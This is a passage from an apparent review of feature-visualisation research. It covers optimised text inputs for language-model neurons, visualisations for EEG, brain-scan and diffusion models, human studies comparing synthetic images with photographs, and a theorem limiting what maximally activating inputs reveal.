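*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar gap for 924 neurons of the language model BERT. Unconstrained inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the word that activated each neuron most. The inputs' similarity to their nearest words averaged 0.12, lower than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word wasn't the one that activated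 the neuron most, so looking up the nearest word is a poor way to interpret these inputs.

Baeumel and her co-authors conclude that explaining a neuron by the word that activates it most captures only about 3% of its potential activation. This is true if any vector is allowed as input, but no text gives BERT vectors like the optimised ones. As with noise images, the high activations show how strongly the neuron can respond but very little about how it responds to real input.

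### Mixtures of words

Poerner and colleagues got better results by searching over mixtures of real words. Each position in the text holds a weighted average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, with weights

p = softmax((log s + g) / τ)

where s is a set of probabilities that gradient ascent adjusts, g is random noise that makes the search try different words, and τ is a temperature. Lowering τ concentrates the weight on one word. Without the noise, two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have those same weights at τ = 1, but about 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1. The search starts with broad mixtures and ends close to a sequence of real words.

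The test used Imaginet, a small model trained on image captions. One part predicts the next word and another predicts visual features of the scene. The synthesised five-word texts activated neurons more strongly than the best five-word sequences from the captions did. For a neuron that predicts the word "race", the best caption sequence was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The synthesised text combined words for horse riding and motorcycles and reached 13.32. This suggests that the neuron also responds to motorcycles, which the caption sequences had not revealed, although replacing the motorcycle word and measuring again would test this more directly.

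In the visual part, the synthesised texts rarely contained words such as "a" and "and", which were common in the best captions. Those words were probably in the best captions only because they are common in captions generally.

The method mostly failed on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started from sentences that already excited a neuron, and the search often ended with a lower activation. In one case "hands" was the best word for a position, but the search had given it almost no weight by the time the temperature fell. This can happen if, for example, a unit outputs the smaller of two numbers in an embedding, and three words have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3). An equal mixture of the first two words gives 0.5, so the search discards the third. When it then has to choose a single word, it can only choose one of the first two, which each give 0, although the third would have given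 0.3.

Reconstructing a sentence from a whole layer's activations worked better. Early layers were the easiest to invert. In deeper layers, seemingly random words soon replaced "for", "and" and the commas, while "duties" and "sites" sometimes became "interests" and "venues".

### Swapping tokens, with a penalty for odd text

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, avoid mixtures and change one real token at a time. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), works as follows:

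1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens, and eight different strengths λ for a fluency penalty.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how much each possible swap, at each position, would improve a text.
3. Make 32 new versions of each text, each with one swap chosen at random from the 512 most promising tokens for a position.
4. Run the new texts through the model and keep the best one for each λ.
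5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 300 times in all. Every 30 rounds, keep only one text and rebuild the set from it, to escape local maxima.

The program uses the gradient only to choose which token swaps to try, then measures every activation on real tokens. A poor gradient estimate therefore wastes time but can't produce an incorrect activation value.

For a text t of n tokens, the quantity to maximise is

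a(t) − λ · (1/n) Σᵢ −log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

The average after λ is the cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the text is under a language model. Passages of 12 tokens from the training data of Pythia-12B, the model in these experiments, had an average cross-entropy of 3.7, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 40 per token. Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6 as ordinary text.

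This penalty plays the same role for text as total variation does for images, but it compares each token with the ones before it instead of each pixel with its neighbours. It also removes noise but lowers activation somewhat. For example, Thompson and colleagues searched for texts that would make "dog" the next token. The text "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" gave "dog" a logit 0.97 above the next-highest token's, with a cross-entropy of 4.5. A text that began "canine reading Bh triv" raised this margin to 4.62, but its cross-entropy was 9.8.

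Text that repeats one word has a very low cross-entropy, just as a plain grey image has no total variation. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) therefore accepts only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. In a sample of texts, lower cross-entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings of fluency.

However, total variation is a simple rule, while the fluency penalty comes from a trained network. The formula above equals a(t) + (λ/n) · log p(t), so the language model acts as a learned prior, with the same risk of adding content that does not affect the unit's activation.

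#### Is the penalty necessary?

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, doubt that penalising disfluent text helps. They searched for texts that activate sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Adding a fluency penalty to a plain token-swapping search lowered the activations, and larger penalties lowered them further. Three raters scored texts for 60 features from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). The penalty made no significant difference to the scores. Without the penalty, texts with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645.

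This differs from images, where unconstrained searches end in unreadable noise. The likely reason is that even a meaningless string of tokens contains words a reader can recognise, so the vocabulary already acts as a constraint. But the raters saw each feature's explanation and top dataset examples beside the texts, so their scores measure how well a text fits what was already known about the feature. A text that revealed something new could have scored badly. Cardoso and colleagues' own method, which scored higher, also uses the model's predictions to build its starting texts and adds a fluency penalty late in the search.

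### What the texts revealed

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron of Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The searches also found the Spanish "ejemplo", misspellings such as "exmaple", and combinations such as "i.e. for example", which activated the neuron more than either phrase alone. A search through 500 million tokens of training text had not found these combinations. The combinations suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. Below an activation of about 5, the neuron also responded to many unrelated texts, which cannot be seen from the strongest texts alone.

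Graham and colleagues tested 205 sparse autoencoder features from two language models. Three versions of EPO each produced texts that activated the feature more strongly than the top dataset example for about 95% of the features that allowed a comparison. One feature's top examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but texts about famous people from the past activated it more. Another feature had a misleading published description, and the optimised texts showed that it responded mostly to the number "1". GPT-4o was misled when it wrote texts from the description and the top examples.

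Part of EPO's advantage comes from allowing unusual text. Thompson and colleagues also maximised random directions in Pythia's activations. When they accepted only texts with a cross-entropy below 6, the best examples from 100 million tokens of training text activated these directions slightly more strongly than EPO's texts did. Graham and colleagues used a much looser limit of 9, although they measured cross-entropy with a different model.

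#### Dataset examples are still the usual practice

Most researchers who study units in language models still rely on dataset examples. Cardoso and colleagues call searching a dataset the standard approach, and other work from 2026 supports this. *NeuronScope* (2026) and *ADAG* (2026) have a language model describe a neuron from text excerpts that activate it, and *DLM-Scope* (2026) uses a ranked list of such excerpts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) combines real examples with a list of tokens derived from the neuron's weights. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests its descriptions on documents sampled at different activation levels.

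Researchers use examples from existing text partly because finding them is faster. A single pass through a collection of texts gives examples for thousands of units at once, whereas Cardoso and colleagues needed about 80 seconds per feature. At that rate, the roughly 16,000 features of one of their autoencoders would take two weeks on one graphics processor. Researchers still use such examples, although Tolga Bolukbasi and others showed in 2021 that they can be misleading for BERT.

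Gradient methods for text are also spreading to related tasks. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) look for prompts that control traits such as sycophancy. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* optimises a feature's label rather than an input.

### Signals that people can't read at sight

Anyone can see that a synthetic dog has too many eyes or that a sentence is nonsense, and researchers rely on this both when they choose regularisers and when they interpret the result. Many scientific and medical signals are harder to judge by eye, so researchers need another way to tell whether a synthetic signal is realistic.

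#### Brain waves

An EEG (electroencephalogram) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Truong, Makeig and Delorme (2021), in *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG*, studied a convolutional network that predicts a person's sex from two seconds of 24-channel EEG with about 81% accuracy. They tried various settings from an image visualisation library and chose total variation, jitter and an L1 penalty, which limits the sum of the absolute values.

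The 20 synthetic recordings for each class were hard to judge as raw traces, so the researchers computed power spectra, which show how strong each frequency is, and maps of activity across the scalp. The synthetic "male" recordings had a clear peak at 7–8 Hz that the "female" ones lacked. Real recordings from men and women in the validation data differed at 5–8 Hz and around 10 Hz.

This check shows that the difference exists in real data, but not that the network relies on it. The regulariser affects the spectrum too. A wave with amplitude A and frequency f rises and falls by a total of 4Af every second, so the simplest form of total variation penalises a 20 Hz wave twice as much as a 10 Hz wave of the same height. A lack of high frequencies in the synthetic recordings is therefore weak evidence about the network. The contrast between the classes is better evidence, because both had the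 same penalty.

Dataset examples were no easier to interpret. Some of the real recordings that most activated the class outputs contained strong drifts, probably from eye movements.

#### Brain scans

Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022), in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, added artificial lesions to about half of 136,080 brain scan slices so that they would know what to look for in the visualisations. They trained one network to detect soft, round lesions and another to detect sharp-edged squares. They trained a third to predict sex from unaltered scans of 1,854 people.

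Techniques developed for photographs needed some adjustment for the scans. A filter related to Tyka's bilateral filter smoothed the scans too much, possibly because of their dark background, while total variation had a subtler effect. Rotating and moving the image left artefacts at its edges. The researchers also varied the brightness at random, which they call "jitter", although the word usually means small shifts in the image's position.

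Both lesion networks detected lesions with more than 99% accuracy, and their images showed rectangles for the square lesions and a honeycomb of circles for the round ones. The researchers judged the match by eye and knew which shapes to expect, but the difference between the two networks' images is still good evidence that the method can recover a simple pattern.

The sex classifier was 92% accurate, yet its images remained blurry and hard to interpret. Eitel and colleagues suggest that it needed more training data. The regularisers may also have removed the pattern, or the real difference may be spread too thinly across the brain to form a recognisable shape. Nobody knows what the correct image would look like, so nobody can tell from the image alone which explanation is right. Expert knowledge helps only partly, as the pathologists' disagreements over synthetic tissue images showed.

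#### Inside a diffusion model

Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of an image, which a separate network, the decoder, turns into pixels. The compressed numbers mean nothing to a viewer, but the decoded picture does. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, from May 2026, Adam Szokalski and Mateusz Modrzejewski used this to visualise raw channels and sparse autoencoder features in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They worked in four stages:

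1. Find up to three denoising steps at which the unit is most often among the most active.
2. Generate a starting image while amplifying the unit.
3. Change the compressed image z by gradient ascent for 100 steps, with the model set to one of those denoising steps.
4. Decode the result into a picture.

The decoder was trained on values that mostly lie between −3 and 3, with a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. Two new penalties keep the search close to that range:

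R_range = average of max(0, |z| − 3)²

R_moment = |mean(z)| + |standard deviation(z) − 1|

Total variation helped the raw channels but washed out the structure in most of the autoencoder features, so the researchers turned it off for those. Every search that started from random noise instead of a generated image ended in noise.

Several features gave recognisable pictures, including roses, cables and waterfall foam. Feature 9984 was the most informative, producing diagonal strokes from the top left to the bottom right. Its dataset examples shared a diagonal composition that was easy to miss, but no object or texture. The images generated by amplifying this feature showed no consistent diagonal, so the strokes probably didn't come from the starting image.

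Other searches failed. Raw channel 25 gave a mixture of fur, eyes, noses and paws. Raw channel 1214 gave butterfly shapes at one denoising step and noise that changed with the random seed at the other two. Feature 10331 gave a clear human figure at two steps. At the third, it gave plain images resembling the starting image, with an activation of only 1.8, compared with 6.7 at its strongest.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose the settings and judged the results by eye. They attribute the failures of the raw channels to unnatural patterns that excite units with several meanings, and note that channel 25 reached an activation of 14.3 when its normal range was 3 to 5. But feature 9984, one of the successes, also reached 10.6, far above its normal maximum of 3 to 4. An unusually high activation therefore doesn't distinguish the failures from the successes, and the judgement depends on whether a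 person recognises something in the picture.

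## Do the images help people predict what a unit will do?

People rated how clearly they could see a shared concept in EnergyDPS images, but a clear image can still give the wrong idea of a unit. Prediction is a stricter test. If a synthetic image shows what a unit responds to, someone who has studied the image should be able to say which of two new photographs will activate the unit more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on units inside a network in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*.

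Each unit was a channel of Inception V1, averaged over all positions. In the standard version of the task, one side of the screen showed nine reference images that strongly activate the unit, and the other side showed nine that give it very low activations. In each trial, the reference images were either all photographs or all synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Two new photographs, the queries, appeared in the middle. Participants chose the query they expected to activate the unit more and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. Guessing would give 50% correct.

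Among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, ranked by how strongly they activated the unit, the strong query was between 91st and 110th and the weak query was among the 20 lowest. Borowski and her co-authors chose such extreme queries because they wanted to know how well people could do under favourable conditions.

### Photographs worked better than synthetic images

The first experiment tested ten people familiar with convolutional networks on 45 channels. They were close to chance without any reference images, but chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. With photographs, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly, and more often said they were very confident. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they worked better than the synthetic images.

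The second experiment had 23 participants, 80 channels and several ways of presenting the references. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later repeated the first experiment online with 260 people, half of whom saw synthetic references and half photographs (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*).

| Experiment | References | Synthetic | Photographs |
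|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 people | Nine strong and nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 people | Nine strong and nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 people | One strong | 65% | 73% |
| Online repeat, 260 people | Nine strong and nine weak | 65% | 84% |

Photographs did better than synthetic images in every row. The score for synthetic images also varied much more between experiments, so 82% is probably a high estimate of how much they help. Many publications present a unit with a single strongly activating image. When that image was synthetic, people were wrong about a third of the time, even on these easy queries.

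Borowski and colleagues found no reliable difference between the 10 experts and the 13 non-experts, but with so few people they could have missed a small one. They also compared random channels with nine that they or others had picked because their synthetic images looked easy to interpret. People did at most slightly better on the hand-picked channels, which is some reassurance that published examples are not unusually informative.

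The averages combine channels with very different results. For one channel, four of ten people were right with synthetic references, compared with nine of ten with photographs. For another, these numbers were reversed. With ten answers per channel, some reversals will occur by chance, but synthetic images may occasionally show something that the photographs don't.

#### Matching by resemblance

Photographs may have an advantage in this task because the queries are photographs too. Participants said they had compared colours, edges, repeated patterns and small objects. Suppose a unit responds to beaks. The photographs that activate it most strongly will also show feathers, branches and sky, and so will the correct query. Someone who notices only the sky can choose correctly without knowing that the unit responds to beaks. A good synthetic image would not provide this clue, because it would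 show beaks and no sky.

Borowski and her co-authors reply that these methods are meant to explain how units behave on natural images. They add that synthetic images are supposed to show more precisely what a unit responds to because they lack such accompanying details, and that this precision should have helped people predict. This is a good defence of photographs as a tool for prediction, but the score doesn't show whether people had identified the cause of the activation or something that usually appears with it.

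The synthetic images also activated their channels about ten times as much as the photographs did. The researchers could not easily remove this difference, because stopping the search early to match the photographs' activations produced images with little contrast and hardly any meaningful content.

### One photograph with different parts covered

Zimmermann and colleagues' main experiment tests whether people know which part of an image matters to a unit. It uses two copies of a photograph that strongly activates the unit. In each copy, a plain-coloured square of 90 × 90 pixels covers about 16% of the image. A program tries every position for the square and keeps the two that give the lowest and highest activation. Participants then choose the copy they think activates the unit more. For a unit that responds to fur, they should choose the copy in which the square covers the grass instead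 of the dog.

The experiment used 18 channels of Inception V1 and five reference conditions, with 50 online participants in each. In four conditions, the references were synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that most affected the unit's response. In the fifth, participants saw no references.

People were right 60% of the time without references, 67% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with the other three kinds of reference. Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did, even though the task should have favoured synthetic images. Showing both together did not help further.

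People scored above chance without references, at 60%, because they could guess which part of a photograph was likely to matter. Always choosing the copy that shows more of the main object would score 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform region. With reference images, people scored at most four percentage points higher than these simple rules.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, since two of the researchers did the whole task themselves and scored only one to six points higher. The task may have limited the scores. Even the blurred photographs, which directly showed the important patch, gave no improvement. People also tended to do better when the activations of the two copies differed more, and for some photographs the difference was small. A fixed-size square may cover only part of what the unit responds to. The results therefore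 support the claim that the kinds of reference are about equally useful more strongly than the claim that people can't understand these units.

### Larger and newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the original task of choosing between two photographs to test whether networks larger than Inception V1 have clearer units. Larger networks might, because they have more units to divide the work among. The researchers sampled about 84 units from each of nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people. Of those answers, 76,000 passed their quality checks.

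With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network. Inception V1, with 6.8 million weights, was at least as easy to predict as ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. A ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images with captions was no easier to predict than one trained on ImageNet. People scored lower with synthetic references than with photographs for all seven networks where the researchers tried both. The researchers did not try synthetic references for the two vision transformers because the usual method gave incoherent images.

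Synthetic images were significantly more helpful for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training than for any other network except Inception V1. This agrees with the earlier finding that activation maximisation gives recognisable features in adversarially trained networks even without a regulariser. Photographs were still far more helpful than synthetic images for this ResNet-50.

The method for making the images had been tuned on Inception V1, which could have put the other networks at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore chose the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each unit, using the strongest diversity term that still let the images activate the unit at least as much as any photograph. A strong diversity term can add details that the unit ignores, so this choice may have made synthetic images in general less helpful.

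### Do newer methods help more?

Fel and colleagues used the covered-photograph task to compare MACO, which fixes the Fourier magnitudes, with the 2017 method. Each of the 174 participants saw images from the 2017 method, MACO images, MACO images with a mask hiding regions that had little influence on the search, or no images. The units were class outputs of VGG-16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

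People who saw MACO images, with or without the mask, chose correctly significantly more often than those who saw images from the 2017 method. People who saw the 2017 images did not do significantly better than those who saw no images. The 2021 study found a seven-point benefit, but it used channels inside Inception V1, the network the method was developed for. The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict.

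The result is good evidence that MACO's images are more useful than the older ones for these networks. It is less certain how much they reveal about the network, because the units were classes. Someone who recognises a shark in the synthetic image can choose the copy of the photograph in which the shark is visible, and the words "white shark" might have helped just as much. The study had no condition with class names or photographs as references, so it can't show whether MACO works better than either.

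The main user study of VITAL, which matches the activations of real images, asked Görgün and colleagues' 58 participants for judgements instead of predictions. It had three parts:

1. Rate from 1 to 5 how well a class image fits the name of the class.
2. Rate from 1 to 5 how well the image for a unit inside the network fits the photographs that activate the unit most.
3. Describe a class image in a word or short phrase, without being told the class.

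VITAL scored highest in all three parts. In the first two, roughly ten times as many VITAL images as images from the other methods received a 4 or 5. In the third, a text model measured the similarity between each description and the class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'.

The second part is weak evidence about the units. VITAL builds its image from patches that strongly activate the unit, so a high rating mainly shows that the image resembles the kind of photograph it was made from. The third part is a fairer test of whether people can recognise the image, but it is no better a test of whether the image shows what the network relies on. Görgün and colleagues also report a separate study, modelled partly on the MACO study, in which participants chose between options and VITAL did best.

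### Choosing by elimination

Colin and colleagues found another problem with the task of choosing between two photographs. Participants can sometimes find the answer using only the weak references, which show what the unit does not respond to. If several weak references show corn and so does one of the queries, the other query is probably correct, even if the participant doesn't know what the strong references have in common. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants had described this strategy.

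To measure its effect, Colin and colleagues repeated trials from the 2023 study but replaced the strong references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000, which contain little information about the unit. The weak references stayed the same. If people needed to understand what excites the unit, they should have scored 50%. Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, with 62 participants, and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, with 46. Both results were significantly above chance.

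In the 2023 study, people scored 83% with photographs for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which suggested that ResNet-50's units were slightly easier to understand. But ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32's is about 26 points above its own, so the order reverses. This correction is only approximate, because people may rely less on elimination when the strong references are informative. Still, a three-point difference between networks can't be trusted when their baselines differ by more than six points.

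Elimination is less of a problem for the comparison between synthetic images and photographs. Borowski and colleagues also tested strong references without weak ones, and photographs still did better. The covered-photograph task had no weak references.

What people learn from weak references is also less relevant to the rest of the network. Borowski and her co-authors measured activations before the ReLU, which sets all negative values to zero, so the difference between slightly and very negative values doesn't reach later layers.

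### Clicking on the right place

Colin and colleagues' replacement tasks asked people to click where a feature would be active or to describe it in words, so there was no second photograph to eliminate. The researchers chose features from the six vision transformers by taking 559 photographs from different broad classes and selecting the three features that mattered most for the model's prediction on each photograph.

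They compared each click with a heat map made by RISE, a relative of occlusion that covers random parts of the photograph. Let p be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than the clicked pixel's, and m the same share for the heat map's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 · p / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

If m is 0.7 and the clicked pixel is at 0.85, the score is 0.75, or 75 on the scale from 0 to 100. Clicking on a spot of average activation scores 50, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But random clicks would score 75 − 50m on average, which is 40 in this example.

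ViT-B, a transformer trained on labels, had the highest click score (see the earlier table). The results for the descriptions were similar, with ViT-B again near the top. Their average similarity to the relevant image patches, measured by CLIP, had medians between 0.253 and 0.274, compared with 0.19 for descriptions paired with the wrong feature's patches.

ViT-B's lead depends partly on the heat map method. When the researchers scored the same clicks with a different method, all six models scored lower. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 and CLIP fell from about six points to less than two.

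Models had higher click scores if their features were active in small regions instead of across the whole image. The rank correlation between this property and the click score was 0.91. A small region probably gives people something definite to look for. Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict the click score, though six models are too few to rule out a connection.

In the click task, people may often be right without understanding the feature, because many photographs have one prominent object and they can simply click on it. Asking a separate group to click without seeing any explanation would show how often this happens. The task also can't show whether synthetic images help, because every participant saw them together with photographs.

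### Moderate activations

Most of these experiments used queries that activate a unit far more than ordinary photographs do. In the standard version of the 2023 study, the strong query was among the 200 most activating images in a training set of about 1.2 million. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated that study on two networks, using less extreme queries but keeping the references as extreme as before. They began at the 99th percentile, where about 12,000 training images activate the unit more than the strong query does.

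Such a query is still in the top 1%, but people did much worse. With synthetic references they were close to chance. Photographs still helped, but scores with them also fell sharply, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The researchers did not try synthetic references on these harder queries because people were already doing badly with them. The units that people predicted best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they predicted best in the harder versions.

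One possible reason is that moderately activating photographs contain a weaker form of the same pattern, which people find hard to see. Another is that the unit responds to different things at moderate levels, like the DINOv3 feature for tennis courts and balls. Zimmermann and his co-authors consider the second explanation unlikely because the activations of the 15 channels they plotted had a single peak and a smooth tail. However, overlapping responses to several things can also produce a smooth curve, so the plots don't rule it out.

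People can therefore score well on extreme queries while knowing only part of what a unit does. Suppose a unit's activation reaches 10 for cat faces and 6 for cars. If its 200 strongest photographs all show cats, the references and the strong queries will too. Someone who always chooses the cat will then get every answer right without learning that the unit also responds to cars.

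## Does a synthetic image show how a unit treats natural ones?

People may fail to predict a unit's behaviour from a synthetic image because they misread the image, or because the image excites the unit through different neurons from the ones that photographs activate. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested the second explanation by comparing activations inside the network, so the result didn't depend on what anyone saw in the images.

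### Comparing activations layer by layer

Photographs of one class usually share features. Most photographs of cats show paws, for example, so a neuron that responds to paws should be active for most of them. If a synthetic image for a "cat" output shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same neurons as the photographs do throughout the network.

Geirhos and his co-authors checked this for the class outputs of Inception V1, because training determines what each of these units should respond to. They proceeded as follows:

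1. Pick ten ImageNet classes at random and make ten synthetic images for each, with the method from *Feature Visualization*.
2. Run the synthetic images and the validation photographs of these classes through the network, and discard any photographs that the network misclassifies.
3. In each layer, measure how similarly the network responds to two images by computing the rank correlation between their activations.
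4. Average this similarity over pairs of photographs from the same class (s_same), pairs of photographs from different classes (s_diff), and pairs made up of a photograph and a synthetic image for its class (s_syn).

They then rescaled the result for each layer:

score = (s_syn − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A score of 1 means the synthetic image is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to each other, and a score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than a photograph from another class. If the three averages are s_same = 0.3, s_diff = 0.1 and s_syn = 0.15, the score is 0.25. The researchers compared only a sample of pairs because comparing all 1,000 classes in the network's 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years.

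The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. Borowski and colleagues had measured very high activations for synthetic images, but these can't explain the low scores by themselves, because a rank correlation stays the same if every activation in a layer grows by the same factor.

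### What the low scores mean

Low scores in the earliest layers matter little, since a synthetic image doesn't need the edges and colours of a photograph. The middle layers matter more, because *Feature Visualization* describes units there that respond to parts of objects. A synthetic image that doesn't activate these units as photographs do is poor evidence of how the network recognises the class from its parts. The rise in scores near the end doesn't establish that the network processes both kinds of image alike. The search maximises the class output, so it has to produce suitable activations in the layers just before it, but it can do so through earlier activations that differ from those photographs produce.

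Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs. The evidence for this is good but indirect, because the correlation counts every neuron in a layer equally, whether or not the class output depends on it. Suppose a layer has five neurons and the output depends only on the first. A photograph produces the activations (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) and a synthetic image produces (5, 1, 2, 3, 4). Their rank correlation is 0, although the output is the same for both. Photographs of sharks also resemble each other because most of them show the sea, so a synthetic image without sea scores lower even if the output doesn't depend on the sea. Weighting each neuron by its influence on the output would make the check more specific.

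One of the paper's reviewers asked whether the synthetic images fail simply because they are unlike the photographs the network was trained on. To find out, the researchers recalculated s_same and s_diff with two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the ImageNet classes, and NINCO has photographs of things that belong to none of them. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same kind from either collection were still much more similar to each other than a synthetic image was to a photograph of its class.

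Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result. However, both photographs in each of these pairs came from the same collection and could share its peculiarities, while the synthetic images were compared with photographs of a very different kind. The researchers accept that synthetic images may be much further from ImageNet photographs than NINCO images are. That would explain the low scores, but it would not make the synthetic images a better guide to how a unit treats photographs.

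The check covered only one network, one way of making images and ten class outputs. Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might give different results.

### An image can pass and still mislead

A high score doesn't show that an image is a good explanation. Geirhos and his co-authors give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. One of its units responds to grass and ignores cows. A synthetic image of a realistic cow on grass would score highly for this unit, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit responds to cows.

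They describe passing as necessary but not sufficient. The same example suggests that "necessary" should be qualified too. The most faithful image for the unit would show only grass, and it would probably match the photographs less well than the misleading image with the cow. A somewhat lower score is therefore not always a fault. A score near 0 is more clearly a fault, because even an image of plain grass should activate the neurons that respond to grass in photographs.

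Dataset examples pass easily because they are photographs. A method that simply returned a stored photograph of the class would score about 1 without revealing anything new. Methods designed to imitate the activations of photographs, such as VITAL from Görgün and colleagues, have a similar advantage, because a high score would partly reflect that design.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduces another such method and reports its results on the check. The method starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximises

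a(τ(x)) − λ · ‖Φ(τ(x)) − Φ(τ(x₀))‖

where τ is a random transformation, the same for both images, and Φ gives the activations of a layer, usually an early one. The penalty keeps the network's response in that layer close to its response to the photograph.

The researchers applied this to 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes, using Inception V1. Conventional synthetic images again did badly. With a suitable λ, the accentuated images were more similar to photographs of their class than those photographs were to each other, even though the comparison excluded each image's starting photograph. Starting from a photograph was not enough, because the search drifted away from natural activations without the penalty.

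A score can exceed 1 if the synthetic image contains what photographs of a class have in common without the details particular to each one. Suppose that a quarter of the variation in each photograph's activations is common to the class and the rest is particular to the photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.25, while an image with only the common part has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. Accentuation may raise the score by strengthening these common features, which could include the grass in photographs of cows as well as the cows themselves.

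*Feature Accentuation* also shows how a natural-looking result can mislead. The researchers started from a photograph of an iguana and maximised "school bus", one of the classes that the photograph suppressed most. The result had features of a school bus, so a viewer might think the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. To prevent this, the researchers use a heat map to hide the parts that are unimportant to the unit, and they scale the map across many photographs so that weak responses don't look strong. In their test of human prediction, people were correct only slightly more often with accentuated images (58.4%) than with dataset examples (55.9%).

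### What the highest and lowest points reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its accuracy. They then proved a theorem about whether any form of activation maximisation could guarantee a reliable picture of an unknown unit.

The theorem assumes that the search finds the input with the highest activation, and that we also know the input with the lowest activation and the activations at both points. It is about how well anyone could use these four facts to predict the activation for some other input.

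Take two units with a single input between 0 and 1:

a(x) = x and b(x) = x²⁰

Suppose x measures how closely an image matches a certain curve, and units a and b both have their lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1. Activation maximisation would give the same image for both. But at x = 0.9, a's activation is 0.9 and b's is about 0.12, so a responds to rough matches and b only to nearly perfect ones. A prediction based only on the synthetic image would have to be the same for both units, and the best compromise, 0.51, would be wrong by 0.39 for each.

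The proof uses a more extreme pair:

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = min(1, 2x)

Suppose two functions, f₁ and f₂, range from 0 to 1, and both are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Someone who had never seen a synthetic image could guess 0.5 everywhere and never be wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and his co-authors build such pairs for any positions of the highest and lowest points. In most of the cases they study, knowing the extremes therefore doesn't reduce the largest possible error.

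They considered three tasks: predicting the exact activation, predicting it to within a chosen error, and predicting whether it is closer to its highest or lowest value. The table shows when the four facts guarantee success.

| What we know about the function | Exact value | Within a chosen error | Closer to highest or lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
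| It is a neural network trained to minimise its average error | No | No | No |
| Its output changes by at most L times the change in input (Lipschitz) | No | No | Only for small L |
| It consists of straight pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs grow (monotonic) | No | No | No |
| It never curves downwards (convex) | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant (affine) | No | No | No |
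| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions, the extremes may help a little, because the proof limits the error to a quarter of the range instead of half. Functions a and b above are both convex and monotonic, so they illustrate two of these rows.

It may seem surprising that the guarantee fails even for a weighted sum. Consider these two functions, with each input between 0 and 1:

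g₁(x) = 0.99x₁ − 0.01x₂ + 0.01

g₂(x) = 0.01x₁ − 0.99x₂ + 0.99

Both g₁ and g₂ are lowest at (0, 1), where they equal 0, and highest at (1, 0), where they equal 1. At (1, 1), g₁ is 0.99 and g₂ is 0.01. The maximising input shows only the sign of each weight, because maximisation pushes each input value to one of its limits.

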